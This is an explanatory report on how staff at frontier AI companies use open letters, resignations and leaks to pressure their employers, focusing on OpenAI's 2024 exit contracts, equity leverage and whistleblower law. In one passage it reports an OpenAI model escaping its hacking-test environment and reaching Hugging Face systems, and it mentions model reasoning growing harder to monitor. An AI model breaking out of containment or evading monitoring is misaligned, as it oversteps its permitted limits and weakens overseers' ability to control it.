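# Employee Open Letters and Resignations as Pressure on AI Companies

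## How AI company staff speak out, and what counts as a result

Since 2024, employees of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, have tried to change their employers' conduct by signing open letters, resigning in public and giving documents to the press. Most of the cases concern OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 and which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Staff have objected to military work, to contracts that stopped former colleagues from criticising the company, and to the way particular models were released. A few of these efforts ended in a rewritten contract or a new law, while others ended in a sympathetic statement or a dismissal.

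Insider voice is any attempt by current or former staff to change a company by speaking up, internally or in public. Exit is leaving or credibly threatening to leave. An engineer who complains to her manager uses only voice; if she resigns and publishes her reasons, she uses both.

### What staff know, and why much of it breaks no law

A company that trains a frontier model tests it before outsiders can. Staff see the raw results and hear the arguments over whether to release the model anyway. Outsiders see mostly what the company publishes, which may not be much. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, cites a 2024 index that scored 14 large developers on public transparency. On average, they scored 47% for disclosing risks, 31% for disclosing what they did to reduce them and 15% for disclosing the effects of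 their models in use. Those scores are two years old, and California, Illinois and New York have since passed laws on frontier AI, so the gap between what staff and outsiders can see has probably narrowed.

Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, had been working out why the reasoning of the company's newest models had become harder to monitor, a question that an outsider could hardly take up without access to the company's systems. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter about their dismissals, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". They had an obvious stake in that claim, but two lawyers without the same stake, Bullock and Arnold, came to much the same view in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025). They wrote that often only the people who helped to build a model have the information and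 expertise to identify its risks. They also point to securities trading, where companies must by law report a great deal to the government. Even there, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012.

Whistleblower law encourages workers to share what they know by barring employers from punishing them for certain reports, called protected disclosures. But no general federal statute covers private-sector staff in the United States. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls California's general statute the most important one for frontier AI employees. That statute protects reports that someone violated a law or regulation, but many of the dangers that worry AI staff involve no such violation.

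Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical company that trains a model that outperforms its rivals. A routine safety evaluation then finds that users can, with some effort, get the model to plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to evade, releases the model and misdescribes the test results in public. A prosecutor might find a charge that fits after a disaster, but until then it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law. The legal position of an employee who takes the test results in confidence to a government agency and loses her job for it is just as uncertain.

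In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of the environment where the company was testing its hacking skills and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, think it is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the danger and warned a government body. California's newer AI statute, SB 53, covers some reports of danger, but only where the risk reaches more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

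### Five channels

Staff who want to change something can take it to five different audiences.

- An internal report goes to a manager, a safety committee or the board. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch; the company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said that her objections had nothing to do with it.
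- An open letter goes to the company and the public at once. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the Right to Warn letter, which asked AI companies not to punish staff who raise concerns about risk.
- A public resignation joins exit to voice. David Robinson, who says that he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, left in the autumn of 2026 and argued in *The Atlantic* that the company's "culture is broken", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).
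- Documents can go to a journalist. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported on exit paperwork that OpenAI had given to departing staff.
- A formal disclosure goes to a regulator. Lawyers for OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the SEC to argue that the company's agreements violated securities rules.

Reporting a concern internally is the easiest way to speak out, but it is also the one where retaliation is hardest to prove. Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody could prove retaliation in the January case, whether or not it happened, and that everyone still at the company can see this. Safety researchers have an additional problem because the company pays them to raise concerns. The advocacy group AIWI warns that an employer may therefore argue that they were only doing their job and deserve no whistleblower protection.

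People also combine internal and public channels. Korbak and his two colleagues addressed their letter to OpenAI's own oversight bodies, asked for it to circulate among staff, and published it.

A company's board can order it to change course, and a regulator sometimes can, but journalists and the public cannot. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that pressure can still work because many people at the companies want to do right, and because managers fear that staff will decide they work for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. He calls the track record of such pressure "pretty remarkable" for the effort that has gone into it. He is also urging more people to apply it, so his verdict needs checking case by case.

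### Equity, vesting and share sales

A departing employee mostly stands to lose equity, a stake in the company that she receives on top of her salary. She earns it gradually, through a process called vesting. Start-ups commonly add a "cliff", which means that nothing vests in the first year and then a quarter of the grant vests at once. On a four-year grant worth $4 million, an employee who leaves in month eleven gets nothing, while one who leaves just after month twelve gets $1 million. OpenAI dropped its cliff in December 2025, so new staff earn equity from their first day (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*).

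Employees ordinarily expect to keep their vested equity (equity they have already earned) when they leave. In exit contracts that came to light in 2024, OpenAI threatened to claw back (cancel or take back) the vested equity of anyone who would not promise silence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, put nearly $2 million at risk.

Even safe equity in a private company is hard to turn into cash, because the shares don't trade on an exchange. Staff usually sell through a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy their shares at a set price. OpenAI staff at first sold "profit units", which Victor and Woo, in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, describe as essentially rights to the company's future profits.

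The company sets the rules for these sales. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees*, reports that SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock at $210 a share in December 2024. Roughly 400 current and former employees qualified by holding stock that OpenAI had issued to them more than two years earlier, and each could sell up to $10 million. The eligible stock was worth $2 billion, so staff could easily have offered more than SoftBank would take. In that case, current employees came first, and former employees could count on selling only $2 million each.

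The sums have since grown. According to Allocations' *OpenAI tender offer explained*, more than 600 people sold about $6.6 billion of OpenAI stock in October 2025, which works out to an average of up to $11 million each. In early 2026, Anthropic was planning its own employee stock sale at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026).

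A company that controls every sale of its shares has little need to claw back a critic's equity, because it can exclude her from the next sale. OpenAI's earlier rules for such sales put former staff at a disadvantage and penalised those who had joined competitors. A stock-market listing removes most of this power. Dina (2026) reported in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* that Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and that staff could sell 10% of their holdings that day. Most other holdings stay frozen for up to 180 days, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). After that, an Anthropic employee who falls out with the company can sell to anyone.

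### Two kinds of silence

Contracts restrict speech in two ways that people often confuse. A confidentiality clause forbids revealing the company's non-public information, while a non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even with public information.

Suppose a former employee reads a safety report on her old company's website and writes that the testing looks careless. She breaches a non-disparagement clause but not a confidentiality clause, because she has revealed nothing secret. If she instead tells a friend that an unreleased model performs well, she breaches confidentiality but disparages nobody. Companies have an ordinary reason for confidentiality clauses, since without them a rival could hire one engineer and gain a year of research. That reason is much harder to apply to a lifelong ban on criticism, like the one in OpenAI's exit paperwork.

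Either clause can keep people quiet without a lawsuit. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but LawAI notes that the agreements still deter people, because nobody can be sure beforehand what a court will do. Trade secret law applies on top of any contract. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Here too, an employee worried about a danger that breaks no law is not protected.

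### Grading the outcome

Companies answer their staff in ways that differ a great deal in what they cost, and four grades keep the answers apart.

A binding change is a written change to a contract, law or budget that others can enforce. Examples are a signed release from a non-disparagement clause and SB 53, which requires certain AI companies to set up anonymous reporting channels, according to Bloomberg's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. A policy change is a new company rule or practice that the company can withdraw on its own. An endorsement is a statement of agreement that doesn't commit the company to anything checkable. For example, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki endorsed a concern of the company's safety staff when he said that he and his colleagues "want to prevent a race into unmonitorable architectures", but he did not promise any specific action or restraint.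 The last grade is no change, which so far applies to the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Senators introduced it in May 2025, and it was still pending in early November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Some company responses move from one grade to another. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators, known as embedded evaluators, ongoing access like that of an employee. The promise is more than an endorsement because it can be checked, but it becomes a policy change only once evaluators are working inside the company. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to back away from the promise.

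The grades measure how firmly a change holds, not how much it matters. They also leave out harm to the people who spoke out. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns, and an episode can have that effect even if it also produces a new rule.

### Deciding whether staff caused it

A change that comes after a staff protest may have other causes. Four tests help to judge whether the protest contributed. The first is whether the change came soon after the protest. The second is whether it matches what the staff asked for, which is a weak test when the demand was vague. The third is whether something else could explain it, such as a lawsuit, a regulator, a public accident or competition for recruits. The fourth is whether the company or the decision-makers explained the change, though a company has motives to credit its own judgement, or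 to credit its staff in order to placate them.

OpenAI's share-sale rules are a good test of whether staff pressure led to a change. In June 2024, a few weeks after the row over its exit contracts, the company told employees that current and former staff could now take part "equally" in its annual tender offers. The timing is consistent with a response to staff pressure, and so is the content, since critics had complained about the treatment of former staff. Other explanations are harder to rule out, because press coverage and staff anger came at the same time and a company that recruits with equity has its own interest in looking fair. The announcement, as Goldman quotes it, includes no reason for the change, though she links it to the criticism. It seems fair to give current and former staff part of the credit and journalists another part. The result is graded as a policy change, which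 doesn't mean that staff were treated equally in practice, since current employees still had priority in that December's sale if it was oversubscribed.

The end of OpenAI's vesting cliff also favoured staff, but Walker attributes it to competition with other laboratories for engineers. Nothing in his account suggests that a protest contributed.

### The main episodes

- April 2018: Thousands of Google employees sign a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage; in June Google decides not to renew the contract.
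- November 2023: Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threaten to leave for Microsoft unless the board that dismissed Altman resigns; he returns within days.
- May 2024: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resign, and the company dissolves the team, which it had set up to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people.
- May 2024: Press reports reveal OpenAI's exit contracts; the company apologises and promises to drop the disputed terms.
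- June 2024: Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish the Right to Warn letter.
- July 2024: The press reports the OpenAI whistleblowers' letter to the SEC.
- May 2025: Senators from both parties introduce the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect at the start of 2026.
- January 2026: OpenAI dismisses the safety executive who had objected to a product launch.
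- September 2026: Altman promises outside evaluators employee-like access.
- Autumn 2026: OpenAI dismisses Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni; by then 394 of its employees have signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition on the speed of AI development.
- October 2026: Robinson's essay appears; the three dismissed researchers publish their letter, and OpenAI responds with an internal memo and a public statement, as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported.

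## What theory predicts about leaving and speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman gave "exit" and "voice" their technical meanings in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, about how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. He wrote mostly about customers, party members and citizens, but much of his reasoning also applies to employees of AI companies.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

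In Hirschman's theory, customers can respond to a firm's decline by leaving or complaining. Economists of his day mostly studied leaving, because customers who switch to a rival punish a bad firm without having to explain themselves. Political scientists mostly studied complaint. Hirschman thought both groups were overlooking something important.

Leaving is quick and needs nobody's cooperation, but it conveys little information. When a researcher leaves, managers may not know whether she objected to the lab's safety practices or got a better offer. An employee who speaks up tells managers what is wrong, but doing so takes effort, and she can suffer for it.

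People who can leave easily have less reason to complain, yet managers take their complaints more seriously. Suppose two engineers object to the same product launch. One has offers from two rival laboratories, and the other would lose her visa if she lost her job. Managers are more likely to listen to the engineer with the offers, but she can also avoid the argument by accepting an offer.

Airline passengers with few alternatives might complain more, because they can't switch, or less, because the airline has little reason to listen. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) built a model in which customers complain more when few firms compete, and tested it on tweets to major US airlines.

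In *Taking Voice Seriously*, the political scientist Schoppa argues that people have power not only when leaving is easy but also when it is hard, because people who are stuck with a problem have a reason to organise. They have less power in between, presumably because leaving is then easy enough to thin out the protest but too hard for anyone to threaten it lightly. Staff at AI companies could well be in that position. Rivals want to hire them, but if they leave they may have to give up unvested equity or a place in the next share sale.

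Hirschman also worried that when a product gets worse, the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, even though they would have complained most effectively. For example, if a state school gets worse, the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, and the school loses the parents most likely to force an improvement. Something similar can happen in a company. Suppose four members of a ten-person safety team would object to a risky launch and the other six would go along with it. If the four resign in protest, the manager hears no objections to the next launch, even if it is just as dangerous.

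Such departures can even suit the people in charge. Hirschman described lazy monopolies that are glad to lose their most demanding customers, and rulers who let their opponents go into exile. An AI company's leaders may likewise be glad when a safety researcher who keeps objecting resigns, if they can easily replace her.

Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment to the organisation that makes people slower to leave, which gives critics' complaints more time to work. Managers also take a threat to leave more seriously when it comes from a loyal colleague, because they can tell that something is badly wrong.

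But loyal people can also stay too long. Hirschman discussed American officials who disagreed with the Vietnam War but stayed in government. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections everyone expected and could safely discount. Each could tell himself that the policy would get worse without him, and this seemed more convincing as the policy got worse.

A customer can escape a bad product by no longer buying it, but an official can't escape a war by leaving the government that wages it. Hirschman thought that exit in such cases means resigning in protest and continuing to oppose the policy from outside. A safety researcher who believes her employer may cause a catastrophe is in the same position, because resigning doesn't protect her from it.

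Hirschman developed the concept of loyalty less fully than exit and voice, a weakness noted in Encyclopedia.com's entry *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. According to the entry, the effect of a threat to leave also depends on who is leaving, when, and how the departure affects decision-makers' interests. A company about to train its next model would worry far more about losing four people who know how to run the training than forty it could replace within a month.

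Hirschman later found a case in which exit and voice helped each other. In 1989, East Germans left their country in large numbers, and crowds at home chanted "We want out" while others answered "We are staying here". The departures discredited the regime and encouraged those who remained to speak. It probably mattered that everyone could see people leaving. A researcher who publishes her reasons for resigning may embolden her colleagues in the same way, which she can't do if she moves quietly to a rival.

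### When whistleblowing stops the wrongdoing

Hirschman's theory covers any kind of discontent. *Organizational dissidence* (1985), by the organisational researchers Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, is about the narrower case of an employee who reports wrongdoing. It defines whistleblowing as current or former members of an organisation disclosing illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who may be able to act. Whistleblowers seldom have the power to stop the practice themselves, so the result also depends on other people. The paper's model covers both the whistleblower's decision to report and the reaction of the people in authority.

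Ten years later, Near and Miceli (1995), in *Effective Whistle-Blowing*, asked when a report actually ends the wrongdoing. They called whistleblowing effective if the practice stopped within a reasonable time and at least partly because of the report. By that standard, an apology counts for nothing if the practice continues. Nearly 40 US state legislatures had by then passed laws to protect whistleblowers, yet Near and Miceli found hardly any empirical research on what made whistleblowers effective. They therefore offered their conditions largely as predictions for others to test:

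- A complainant does better if she is credible, has power in the organisation and gives her name. Anonymity protects her, but it makes her report harder to check and easier to dismiss.
- The recipient of the complaint needs credibility and power too. A safety committee that can only advise is a weaker recipient than a board that can stop a launch.
- A wrongdoer with little standing is easier to stop than a powerful one, such as the chief executive.
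- Wrongdoing is easier to end when the evidence is convincing, the practice is clearly illegal and the organisation doesn't depend on it.
- An organisation is more likely to respond if its culture treats reporting as proper conduct, and if it isn't too bureaucratic or too powerful to care what outsiders think.

Near and Miceli's conditions favour some complaints from AI staff over others. An employee who objects to a clause in her contract can show it to a lawyer or a journalist, and the company can do without the clause. An employee who thinks her company is training dangerous models too quickly has a much harder case. Her evidence is partly a forecast, and she may not be able to name a law the company has broken. She is also objecting to the company's main business, and quite possibly to a decision by its chief executive. The conditions suggest that she will fail even if she is right and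 the other employee's complaint is trivial by comparison.

### A bargaining inequality

A simple inequality makes the comparison more exact. A company that acts in its own interest concedes a demand when

C < S + R + L

where C is the cost of conceding. The other three terms are the losses that the company expects if it refuses: S from losing staff, R from damage to its reputation and L from legal trouble. Each expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by the probability that refusing will bring it about. For example, a 10% chance of losing $50 million counts as $5 million.

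The table uses invented numbers for two staff demands. The first is that the company drop a contract clause it has never used. The second is that it devote a fifth of its computing power to safety research, the share OpenAI promised its Superalignment team in 2023. The imaginary company spends $10 billion a year on computing and $10 million to replace a researcher.

| Invented figures | Drop an unused clause | Give up a fifth of computing power |
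|---|---|---|
| Cost of conceding (C) | $2 million in legal work | $2 billion a year |
| Expected loss of staff (S) | 10% chance of losing 20 researchers: $20 million | 30% chance of losing 100 researchers: $300 million |
| Expected loss of reputation (R) | 20% chance of losing $50 million: $10 million | 30% chance of losing $500 million: $150 million |
| Expected legal loss (L) | 5% chance of losing $100 million: $5 million | None, because no law requires it |
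| Total expected loss from refusing | $35 million | $450 million |
| What the company does | Concedes | Refuses |

The staff in this example care much more about computing power than about the clause, and their anger would cost the company almost 13 times as much. They still lose, because meeting their demand would cost a thousand times as much. Neither result depends on exact numbers. If the company overestimated its losses over the clause tenfold, refusing would still cost $3.5 million, more than the $2 million for conceding. Even if all 100 researchers were certain to leave over computing power, the expected loss would be only $1.15 billion, and the company would have to be sure of losing 185 before it gave in.

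Staff can reach numbers like that only by acting together, as OpenAI's staff did against its board in November 2023. Each person who joins takes a risk for a benefit that everyone shares, so many will prefer to let others go first. The promise of jobs at Microsoft made it easier for OpenAI's staff to join.

A company can also offer less than staff ask for. Suppose it grants a tenth of what they want, at a cost of $200 million, and this halves its expected loss. That saves $225 million, which is more than the concession costs. Staff should therefore expect partial concessions to large demands, and promises that the company can withdraw, since these cost less than binding ones.

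The company can also try to reduce the harm it expects from refusing employees' demands. A retention bonus lowers the expected loss of staff, and a non-disparagement clause lowers the expected damage to its reputation. Firing a critic might reduce either kind of harm, but it could also anger her colleagues and lead to a lawsuit.

A researcher who threatens to resign gives the company a reason to concede, but once she has left, conceding won't bring her back. Her departure then affects the company's decision only if others might follow her or if she speaks publicly. So if she resigns without making a demand or explaining why, she gives up most of her bargaining power.

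The inequality unrealistically treats a company as one calculating person. In a large company, the people who approve interviews have different aims from those who design model training, and possibly neither group knows what the chief executive would want. A sensible, easily met request can fail because it reaches someone without the authority to grant it. Managers may also see less harm in conceding because they agree with their staff, or more harm because they fear that one concession will invite many more demands.

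### The dispute over staying or leaving

People who worry about the risks of AI disagree about how much of this leverage exists and how to use it. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that companies fear losing talent. In the terms of the inequality, his argument is mostly about S, the expected loss of staff. He wants employees to object loudly and sometimes to resign, while journalists and experts publicise what the companies do. That publicity raises R, and it may also raise S by making staff uneasy about their employer. He thinks this capacity to put pressure on companies is becoming more important as AI speeds up, because there often won't be time to wait for legislation.

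Wiblin's appeal to Anthropic's staff in late 2026 concerned a draft federal law that the company had been circulating privately. As Wiblin describes it, the draft would let the federal government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary took a detailed case to a single court in Washington and proved an imminent risk. Any order would lapse after 45 days. States would lose the power to require safety plans or independent evaluations, and the draft seemed meant to stop them from halting dangerous models as well. Wiblin urged employees to say the company should not be pushing the bill, and he thought its policy team would probably see reason if they kept up the pressure.

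Public criticism had already had some effect by the time Wiblin wrote. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state powers. But according to Wiblin, the company was offering only to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate the existence of kill switches, not to let them halt training or deployment themselves.

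That response gives some support to the more pessimistic view that companies concede only what is easy to give up. Anthropic offered minor changes and kept the provision that mattered most to its critics. But it may have had other reasons for keeping it. Wiblin himself understands why Anthropic, after its fights with the Trump administration, would not want to give federal officials broad discretion over AI companies. Outsiders had also criticised the bill loudly, so the concessions can't simply be credited to staff.

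A case from outside frontier AI is more discouraging. Wiblin's *Meta's $16 billion scam economy* reviews leaked documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook. They suggest that an anti-fraud team found a screening method that halved the prevalence of scams from China, and that Meta shelved it after briefing Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive. The company disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on fraudulent Chinese advertising agencies, and within months fraud had returned to nearly its earlier level. Staff had gone beyond complaint and built a remedy that worked, but Meta still dropped it. Wiblin takes the documents as evidence of the limits of voluntary self-regulation. They are weaker evidence about public pressure, because Meta had little reason to fear for its reputation while the documents stayed secret.

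Others question whether people who worry about AI should work at these companies at all. 80,000 Hours' *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (2025) includes the view of Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, who opposes it except in some safety roles. Critics have also asked 80,000 Hours to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI, because they think the company has behaved recklessly and should not get free help with recruitment. 80,000 Hours staff have answered that, at frontier AI companies, they don't list jobs that involve making models more capable, and try to list only those that could make a real contribution to safety. A boycott by recruits would put pressure on a company without removing any critics from inside it, though it would also keep new critics out.

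Safety researchers who already work at AI companies face the hardest choice. One argument for leaving is that a company can cite their research as a reason to let risky work continue, and the public may assume that scientists have the danger under control. If the company also discourages them from saying in interviews how worried they are, they mislead people by staying. On this view, they should resign and give that as the reason. Daniel Kokotajlo's case shows that one departure can make it easier for others to speak, and if all the safety researchers resigned together, politicians might finally take the danger seriously.

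A safety researcher at Google DeepMind who has defended staying thinks that a mass resignation would achieve less than this. Much of ordinary model training involves getting a model to do what people want when that is hard to specify. Most of the people who do this would not resign, and a company could easily present their work to politicians as safety research. The researcher also argues that press interviews are a small part of a safety researcher's job. Most of the job is doing research and persuading particular colleagues to use safer methods, and restrictive press rules are weak evidence of whether those colleagues will listen.

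This reply is persuasive about interviews, but it depends on the researcher having real influence inside the company. Hirschman's official dissenters also believed they had influence. A researcher can test hers by asking the company for a small concession and seeing whether it agrees.

Employees can also dissent publicly without resigning. A researcher can say in public that she thinks the race to build ever more capable AI is dangerous, and if the company warns her, she can argue that the subject deserves an exception. The warning may come from a press office following routine, and senior managers may overrule it. If they uphold it, she can still resign and publish the reason. By challenging the warning first, she stays at the company while she can still change the decision, and her colleagues and the public have a clear account of why if she leaves.

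## Contracts that silenced former staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

If companies make the easiest concessions first, dropping a clause from an exit contract should be among the earliest. OpenAI dropped such a clause in May 2024, within a week of the press reporting it. Anthropic relaxed similar terms that July, and Google DeepMind partly relaxed its own in the autumn of 2026. These cases are easier to judge than most because critics objected to specific contract wording, and anyone can check whether it changed.

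### How OpenAI's exit papers worked

Employers commonly offer departing employees severance pay, which they don't otherwise owe, in return for a release of claims (a promise not to sue). OpenAI also wanted a release, but in return it offered equity that the employees had already earned.

*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) was the first press report to describe the contract. A few days later Vox, where Piper worked, published the key documents. OpenAI's separation letter gave anyone with vested units 60 days to sign the release "in order to retain such Units".

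*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from late May 2024, quotes the release as banning "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The ban had no end date. Signers also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever", and even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who broke these promises was liable for all the damage OpenAI might suffer, with no upper limit.

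A researcher who left on 1 March with $2 million in vested units would lose them if she hadn't signed the contract by 30 April. If she signed, and two years later wrote a blog post that drove away an investor, OpenAI could in principle sue her for the lost investment, which might be many times what she kept. She also couldn't warn a colleague who was about to resign, since she would have to mention the contract.

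In practice, people often had much less than 60 days to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within the seven days. Another employee asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

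Most former employees gave in and signed. One refused and looked for a lawyer, and OpenAI sent him new documents with a different threat. If he didn't sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events", the company's share sales. OpenAI could exclude him from these sales and still truthfully say that it had never clawed back anyone's equity.

Both threats relied on the incorporation documents of the company that held OpenAI's equity. Under these documents, departing employees lost their units if they didn't sign within 60 days. OpenAI could also reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion", and it could decide who took part in share sales. Former staff told Vox that withdrawing any one threat didn't reassure them much, because the company had others.

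OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a ban on criticizing the company since at least 2017, when it was still a non-profit and had no equity to give them. It added the provision threatening equity in 2019.

People who read the contract disagreed about how much it covered. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* originally described one passage as forbidding anything that might damage OpenAI's finances. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, thought the passage only stopped people from taking the company's business relationships with them. Another signer had assumed OpenAI couldn't mean to sue over fair criticism, and later learned from lawyers that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. Someone with seven days to decide and no lawyer still had to allow for the worse reading, with most of her savings at stake.

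### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally at least as capable as people. He declined to sign the exit papers, putting at risk nearly $2 million in equity, about 85% of his family's net worth.

Because he hadn't signed, he could confirm in public that OpenAI had given him this choice. His earlier confidentiality obligations still stopped him from describing the company's internal work, but not from criticising the company. A former colleague who had signed would have broken the contract by saying the same thing.

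A company that offers the same contract to hundreds of departing employees should expect someone to refuse it. If 500 leavers each have an independent 99% chance of signing, the chance that all of them sign is less than 1%. But at least three other former OpenAI employees had no such agreement, either because they refused it or because the company never offered it to them, and the press still didn't learn of the contract until May 2024. Somebody had to refuse and also be willing to talk about it, and most people who refuse a bad contract probably prefer to get on with their lives.

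Piper wrote that Kokotajlo "had to surrender" the money. OpenAI said afterwards that it had never cancelled anyone's vested units and would not do so, whether or not the person had signed. Kokotajlo didn't know that when he refused to sign. His apparent loss also made him more persuasive, because it is hard to dismiss someone as a disgruntled ex-employee when he seems to have given up most of his savings so that he could speak.

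### 17 to 23 May 2024

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the heads of the Superalignment team, resigned in mid-May, and outsiders wondered why hardly anyone who had left OpenAI would explain what was happening there. Leike's first public statement was just "I resigned". On Friday 17 May, Piper attributed this silence to agreements in which former staff had signed away the right to criticise the company and even the right to disclose that they had done so.

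OpenAI hadn't replied to the reporter's questions when her story appeared. A spokesperson later told her that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Sam Altman apologised publicly on Saturday 18 May, a little more than a day after the story. He repeated that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and never would. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling it, which he said he hadn't known about but should have. He said the company was already changing the wording and that worried former staff could contact him. Altman withdrew the threat to their equity, but he did not announce a general release from the ban on criticism.

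Other executives apologised to staff. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier. He took the blame for how long it had lasted. According to Vox, the news had caused a "firestorm" among employees.

On Wednesday 22 May Vox published its second report, with the signed documents. OpenAI went much further that day than Altman had on Saturday. It told staff, and then Vox, that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers. It also said it would release former employees from the clauses they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

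OpenAI sent the message to former staff on Thursday 23 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), based on a copy of the message, quotes OpenAI's promise not to cancel any vested units "regardless of whether you executed the agreement".

Vox called this a huge step forward but noted that OpenAI had not promised to let people sell their equity whether or not they signed a document or criticised the company. A spokesperson would say only that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change. This covered price, but the second set of papers had threatened to exclude people from sales altogether. OpenAI addressed access only in June, when it changed its rules for share sales.

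### What the leaders knew

Altman and Kwon had presented the equity provision as an oversight. The documents made both accounts harder to believe, Kwon's more than Altman's.

Kwon had signed the separation letter, together with Diane Yoon, then OpenAI's vice president of people. In one plain sentence, the letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign or lose their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement with the lifelong ban. Kwon may have signed a template without thinking about it, but he could hardly have read the letter without learning of the threat.

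Altman signed the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023. Vox found three signatures on the page, all of them his. The signatures show that he approved the terms and could have known about them, but not that he did know, since lawyers presumably drafted these long documents and chief executives do sign such things without reading every clause. Gizmodo, however, reported that the documents suggested Altman had known. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge, and OpenAI didn't directly answer.

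In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, said in a declaration to the court that Altman was "a person of low integrity". Fortune (2025) reported that Markov accused Altman of lying directly to employees about what he had known of the company's exit agreements and how involved he had been in them. Markov was working for a competitor by then, and his declaration is his own judgement of what Altman must have known. Still, it shows that a former researcher could say something very damaging about OpenAI's chief executive under his own name, which the exit contract would have made extremely risky a year earlier.

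### Whom OpenAI released

Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was releasing most of its former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, except those with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Piper believed that these included Sutskever and probably the OpenAI executives who had left to found Anthropic. OpenAI could have released them too, but unless they released the company in return, they would have been free to disparage it while it remained bound by its own promise. The exception probably left the ban in force for some of the people who knew most about how OpenAI made decisions.

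It was harder to establish whether everyone else had been released from their non-disparagement agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* counted more than 500 people who might have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported their release at the time. There are several innocent explanations for the low number, although it looks bad for OpenAI at first. Most people don't want to associate themselves with a public dispute, and many had no criticism to make.

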